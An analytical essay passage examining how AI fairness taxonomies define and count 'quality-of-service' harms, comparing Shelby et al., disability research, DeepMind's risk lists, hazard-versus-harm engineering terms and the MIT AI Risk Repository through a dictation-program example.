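Shelby and colleagues report "strong definitional and terminological consensus" on allocative, representational and quality-of-service harm in pioneering work on responsible machine learning. In support, they cite the 2017 paper by Barocas and his co-authors, Crawford's keynote of the same year, and a 2022 paper on measuring representational harms in image captions. These works are about allocative and representational harm, not quality-of-service harm. In their conclusion, Shelby and colleagues name only representational and allocative harm as examples of harms with greater consensus.

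Their search is also weak evidence of a consensus. The eight search phrases included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" but not "quality-of-service harm", because the team wanted to reach the literature on the older pair. The review therefore did not look systematically for how researchers used the term, or for researchers who had considered the category and rejected it. The omission could also count in the category's favour, since descriptions of unequal service turned up without a search for the term.

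The taxonomy was also not entirely independent of earlier work on these categories. Shelby et al. thank Barocas, Wallach and Blodgett for helping to improve it, and Wallach had co-written both the 2017 paper and the Fairlearn white paper. Such help is ordinary in scholarship, but it makes the agreement between Fairlearn and the taxonomy less informative than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

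The evidence for the three sub-types is even narrower. Every example in the table comes from the study by Mengesha and her co-authors. These examples show that all three experiences occur among African American users of voice technology, but not that they are the right three for a search engine or a face recognition system. The text cites other work, including a study in which transgender and queer people said that voice assistants were not designed for them, but that study is also about speech.

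Shelby and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They write that harms do not always fit into separate categories and that one system may cause several at once, and they assigned more than one type of harm to about 80% of their sources. The taxonomy is meant for practitioners who know little about harms and need prompts for thinking about a product. Overlap matters little in a list of prompts, because a team can still notice a problem that appears under two headings. Shelby and colleagues also warn against using the taxonomy solely to quantify how much harm a system may do.

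### A test on disability research

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, applied the taxonomy to a literature it had not drawn on heavily. They gathered 423 publications, mostly from 2019 to 2023, and excluded 347, usually because disability or harm was only a minor subject. In the remaining 76, they identified 175 instances of harm. They tagged each instance with every category that seemed to apply, then either chose one "root" harm or split the instance into several, and grouped the results into 48 patterns.

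Wang and colleagues describe quality-of-service harms as "especially prevalent", but their largest category was interpersonal harm, with 61 of the 175 instances. The description fits the sub-categories better, where service or benefit loss was the largest, with 28 instances in 17 papers. They caution against treating the numbers as representative of the real world, partly because they chose journals and conferences that concentrate on individual users. One author annotated the instances, and the team deliberately did not seek agreement on the labels, so another team might have reached quite different totals.

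They found it hard to keep the three sub-types apart. They merged increased labour with service loss, reasoning that the two differ only in severity, since a disabled user either puts in extra effort to get the same result or gets no useful result. They also found that alienation rarely occurred alone. A wheelchair user said that face recognition on a Windows computer "won't recognize me but it will recognize my cat", and that it usually worked after they got out of the chair and onto the floor. This one login problem involved service loss, a great deal of labour and presumably some alienation, so the sub-types look more like aspects of a single bad experience than separate harms.

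Some of the cases would be hard to detect from error rates. Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers found punctuation mistakes in captions more of a hindrance than spelling mistakes, a difference that word error rate does not reflect. A person with Tourette's syndrome said that Zoom's repeated prompts to unmute reminded them of how "weird" they were. The software had probably detected the sounds correctly, so there may have been no error to count.

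Other cases fit the category less clearly. A blind person often cannot check an image description, and a deaf viewer cannot check captions against the sound. Wang and colleagues call this a quality-of-service harm in their introduction but put it under interpersonal harm in their results, where they emphasise the user's dependence on the system. Both classifications are defensible, but the choice affects how many harms are counted in each category.

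Shelby et al. also add a new quality-of-service harm, the rushed or forced adoption of assistive technology. Their example is an institution that replaces human sign-language interpreters with a cheap automatic service that works badly. Deaf people are left worse off, but the software may have no hearing users to compare them with, which would make a gap between groups impossible to calculate. A minimum standard like bounded group loss could still apply if someone asked deaf users what an adequate translation was.

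## The view that unequal performance is a risk or a warning sign

A company that tests its dictation program before release may find the performance gap between the two dialects. Under Shelby and colleagues' definition, the gap is not yet a harm, because no user has had a bad experience. Several frameworks suit this case better because they record the gap as a risk or a shortfall in fairness and leave open whether it has hurt anyone.

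### DeepMind's two names for the gap

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind list 21 risks from language models, including lower performance for some social groups, which they call "a form of discrimination". They explain allocative and representational harm under a different risk, stereotypes and unfair discrimination, so they apparently saw no need to classify lower performance as either of these older categories.

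They also separate lower performance from "exclusionary norms". Their example is facial recognition software that assigns everyone one of two genders. Such software performs worse for one group than another if it misjudges that group's gender more often. The lack of a category for non-binary people is a different fault. Greater accuracy would not correct it, because the software could get a perfect score on a test that offered only two answers.

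Lower performance fits poorly in the part of the list where it appears. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the risks in that part to models accurately reflecting how people write and speak, including their prejudices. But a model that performs poorly on a dialect has failed to reflect how some people speak. A likelier cause, which they give elsewhere, is that training data contain too little language from some communities.

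*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) lists "Lower performance for some languages and social groups" as an observed risk rather than an anticipated one, so its use of "risk" covers things that already happen. PromptRiskDB's online copy of the entry says such disadvantages may be "particularly pernicious" because the law does not typically protect people on grounds of social class or education. A speaker whose dialect marks her as working class may therefore have no legal complaint, which is a good reason to record the gap.

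The second name, "capability fairness", comes from another DeepMind paper, *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022). A model has it when its performance is "equal, or justifiably different, across groups". Rauh and colleagues list it beside representational and allocative harm, but it is a property of a model rather than a harm. They define harm as the real-world effect on people that a test's scores are meant to approximate.

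Rauh and colleagues added capability fairness because researchers rarely measure the real-world disparities that language models cause, whereas a benchmark, a standard test that produces a score, is easier to create. Of the 17 benchmarks they examined, none measured an allocative harm directly and seven compared capability across groups. They thought it reasonable to expect that differences in performance would lead to harm later.

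That expectation is weaker for quality of service than it first appears, because none of the seven capability benchmarks directly tests how well a model serves the person reading its output. In five of them, the group at risk is the group the text is about. A model that answers questions about one group less accurately than questions about another lacks capability fairness, even if the person asking belongs to neither. The other two test whether a model can write in African American English. Rauh and colleagues suggest that a poor score might also indicate poor service to people who use the dialect, if models that write it badly also understand it badly.

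The words "justifiably different" also separate this view from Fairlearn's. A model may write better Spanish than Faroese because far more Spanish text exists. If the developer has already used all the Faroese text it could find, it may reasonably call the difference justified, and the model then has capability fairness. The Faroese speaker still gets a worse letter. Because Fairlearn defines unfairness by its impact, she may still have suffered a quality-of-service harm under its definition. The definition of capability fairness also doesn't say what counts as a justification, so almost any developer could offer a lack of data as an excuse.

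### Hazards and harms

Safety engineers use more exact terms to distinguish a warning sign from an injury, and *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to AI. The table uses them to describe the dictation program, supposing its makers had decided to tolerate a gap of at most 0.05 between the error rates.

| Term | Meaning | Dictation program |
|---|---|---|
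| Attribute | An observable property of a system or one of its parts | Accuracy on each dialect |
| Measure | A number that stands for the attribute | Word error rates of 0.05 and 0.20 |
| Criterion | The limit for acceptable values | A gap of at most 0.05 |
| Hazard | A condition outside the limit, from which harm could follow | A gap of 0.15 |
| Harm | An adverse experience that results from the system's use | Five minutes spent correcting a letter |

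The main argument for calling the gap a hazard is that it does not automatically lead to harm. If nobody who speaks the second dialect uses the program, the gap harms no user. If some speakers do use it, the same gap may delay one of them by a few seconds and cause another to lose a job. Nobody can tell from an error rate which of these will happen.

A performance gap is just as urgent when it is called a hazard. Treating it as one gives a company a reason to fix it before release, just as a mechanic replaces worn brakes before they cause a crash. If the company looks only for harms, it may have to wait for complaints.

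But somebody has to choose the criterion. With a limit of 0.20, the dictation program would present no hazard, although its users would have the same mistakes to correct. Rismani and colleagues found an explicit criterion for only 213 of the 791 measures they collected, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the limit. The engineering terms therefore sound more exact than they currently are.

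The paper also somewhat blurs the distinction between hazard and harm. It repeats the definition from *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, which equates quality-of-service harm with disproportionate underperformance, but then gives uneven performance across groups as the hazard that signals this harm. The same fact can hardly be both the harm and the warning of it. Shelby co-wrote both papers, and the later one works better if "harm" refers only to what people experience as a result of uneven performance.

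### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest collection of this kind is less strict about the distinction. In *The AI Risk Repository*, published in *Patterns* in March 2026, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe a database of 1,725 risks that they extracted from 74 existing frameworks. They define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI, and sort the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They describe the subdomains as containing both "hazards and harms", so a problem's inclusion does not imply that it is merely a warning sign.

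Slattery and colleagues built these domains by sorting risks into an existing taxonomy and changing it where risks did not fit. They chose the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, partly because it and its sister papers were among the most cited in their review. Over two rounds of sorting, with 100 risks in each, they reworded several headings to cover more than language models and merged misrepresentation with unfair discrimination. Lower performance, which was item 1.4 in the 2022 taxonomy, became subdomain 1.3, "Unequal performance across groups".

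The team's starting point probably affected the subdomain's name. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* was also among the 74 documents, but it had 194 citations, compared with 668 for the 2022 taxonomy. If the team had started from Shelby and colleagues' five themes, the subdomain might well have had "quality of service" in its name.

Their influence appears in the definition instead. Subdomain 1.3 covers systems that work better for some groups than for others because of design decisions and skewed training data. It lists the results as "unequal outcomes, reduced benefits, increased effort, and alienation of users". The last three match Shelby and colleagues' sub-types of service or benefit loss, increased labour and alienation, and the supplementary notes cite their paper for each one. The subdomain thus combines DeepMind's heading with consequences drawn from the view that harm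 is what users go through.

Unlike Fairlearn, the repository includes causes in its definition. Read literally, the definition would exclude a gap that arises only because one group dictates in noisier rooms. The coding does not fully match the definition. The coders attributed 59% of the risks in 1.3 to AI systems and 24% to humans, although people make the design decisions that the definition mentions. This is probably because they recorded each risk as its source had presented it.

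The MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, uses the same definition of 1.3, but its summary of the whole domain mentions unequal performance across "different groups and individuals". Like Fairlearn's guide, the summary leaves unclear whether a single individual counts.

### One program, several subdomains

The table compares subdomain 1.3 with its two closest neighbours. The last column comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and misuse that uses an earlier version of the MIT categories.

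| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of frameworks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% | 115 |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 1% | 16% | No figure |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 8% | 56% | 253 |

The 1% seems to be 17 entries, judging by the other percentages Slattery and colleagues give for the subdomain. Those entries come from 12 frameworks, three of them with Weidinger as first author. The repository counts categories in other people's lists and does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so the 1% does not show that unequal performance is rare.

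The number is also low because each risk is filed under only one subdomain. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks span several, but their coders chose the most relevant one. For example, a 2024 document from NIST, the US standards institute, mentions performance disparities within a broader entry on harmful bias. The repository's table marks the document under 1.1 but not 1.3, so the disparities were presumably counted as discrimination along with the rest of the entry.

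The same table lists a 2024 taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues under 1.1 and twelve other subdomains, but not under 1.3. The taxonomy draws on AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Either it has no separate category for unequal performance, or the coders thought the relevant category fitted better elsewhere. Either way, someone who searched the repository only under 1.3 would not find the taxonomy.

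The definitions make such choices hard to avoid. Subdomain 1.1 covers unequal treatment that results in unfair outcomes or unfair representation, and the supplementary notes give misidentification and unjust arrest as an example. But a face recognition system that wrongly matches one group more often also performs unequally across groups. Subdomain 7.3 covers systems that fail to work reliably, including on data that their developers did not anticipate during training. A dialect missing from the training recordings fits that description. The notes also mention worldwide inequities in performance under a fourth subdomain, 6.1, which covers concentrated power and unfairly distributed benefits.

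So a coder could put the dictation program in 1.3 for its error rates or in 7.3 for its poor handling of unfamiliar speech. If an employer used the same program, with the same errors, to screen interviews, 1.1 would probably seem more relevant than either.

The incident counts also don't show how many incidents belong to 1.3, because the database's summary page gives totals for only five other subdomains. The page lists 219 incidents for the whole discrimination and toxicity domain. Subtracting the 115 in 1.1 leaves 104 for 1.3 and exposure to toxic content combined. Some incidents may also have been counted elsewhere. A program sorted them, and it could easily have put a voice assistant that fails someone with an unfamiliar accent among the 253 cases of poor capability.

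Better sorting would solve only part of this problem, because an incident report usually describes one event, such as software misunderstanding a caller. A performance disparity is a difference between rates, which one failed call cannot establish. This supports the hazard view, because hazards such as worn brakes are also missing from lists of crashes unless someone later identifies them as a cause.

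It is also unclear whether two people would put the same risk in the same category. In the MIT project, a single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders can use the categories reliably. Such a test could usefully start with subdomain 1.3, which has so few entries that moving five to 1.1 would shrink it by almost a third.

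### What researchers' measures record

Rismani and colleagues faced a similar sorting problem with measures. They searched the computing literature for ways to test whether AI systems follow ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency, and extracted 791 measures from 257 papers. They then assigned each measure a primary harm from Shelby and colleagues' five themes.

| Primary harm | Measures | Share |
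|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | 29.2% |
| Societal | 205 | 25.9% |
| Allocative | 198 | 25.0% |
| Representational | 104 | 13.1% |
| Quality of service | 53 | 6.7% |

The figure of 53 for quality of service is low, given that error rates are among the easiest things to compare between groups. It probably understates how many of the 791 measures could detect a quality-of-service problem, because Rismani and colleagues chose among allocative, representational and quality-of-service harm according to how the original paper had framed its measure. Gaps in outcomes, errors and performance appear as hazards for all three, often with similar measures. If one paper compares error rates in lending and another compares them in speech recognition, the first may add to the allocative total and the second to quality of service. The figure therefore shows how often researchers described their work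 in terms of service.

This result fits poorly with Fairlearn's attempt to pair particular metrics with particular harms. It fits the hazard view better, since one hazard can lead to several kinds of harm. Someone who finds a performance gap still has to look at how people use the system to learn which harm, if any, to expect.

Few of the measures do this. Of the 53 for quality of service, 48 examine the model or its output, and only five examine the interaction between the output and a user. Even a measure that Rismani and colleagues class under user experience can be remote from what anyone feels. One example is the Hellinger distance, which compares two distributions. In a study of music recommendation, the distributions might be the shares of male and female artists in a listener's past choices, p, and in the recommendations, q:

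H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ).

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If 80% of a listener's past choices were by men and the system recommends men and women equally, the distance is about 0.23. A large distance for one group of listeners could mean that the system misunderstands their taste or that they are discovering women whose music they enjoy. It therefore works roughly as a warning sign should, by giving a reason to ask them.

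Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of a single component, such as a model, to a harm that users later experienced. The research on African American speakers comes fairly close, but Koenecke's error rates and Mengesha's accounts of frustration come from different people.

Researchers rarely try to trace a performance gap to an injury. A sceptic could take this as a reason not to call such gaps harms, but it is a poor reason to ignore them, because a company that waited for someone to trace its own gap to an injury might never act. For dictation, at least, this evidence would not be hard to collect. The company could ask speakers of both dialects to dictate the same letter, then measure how long each speaker took to correct the transcript.
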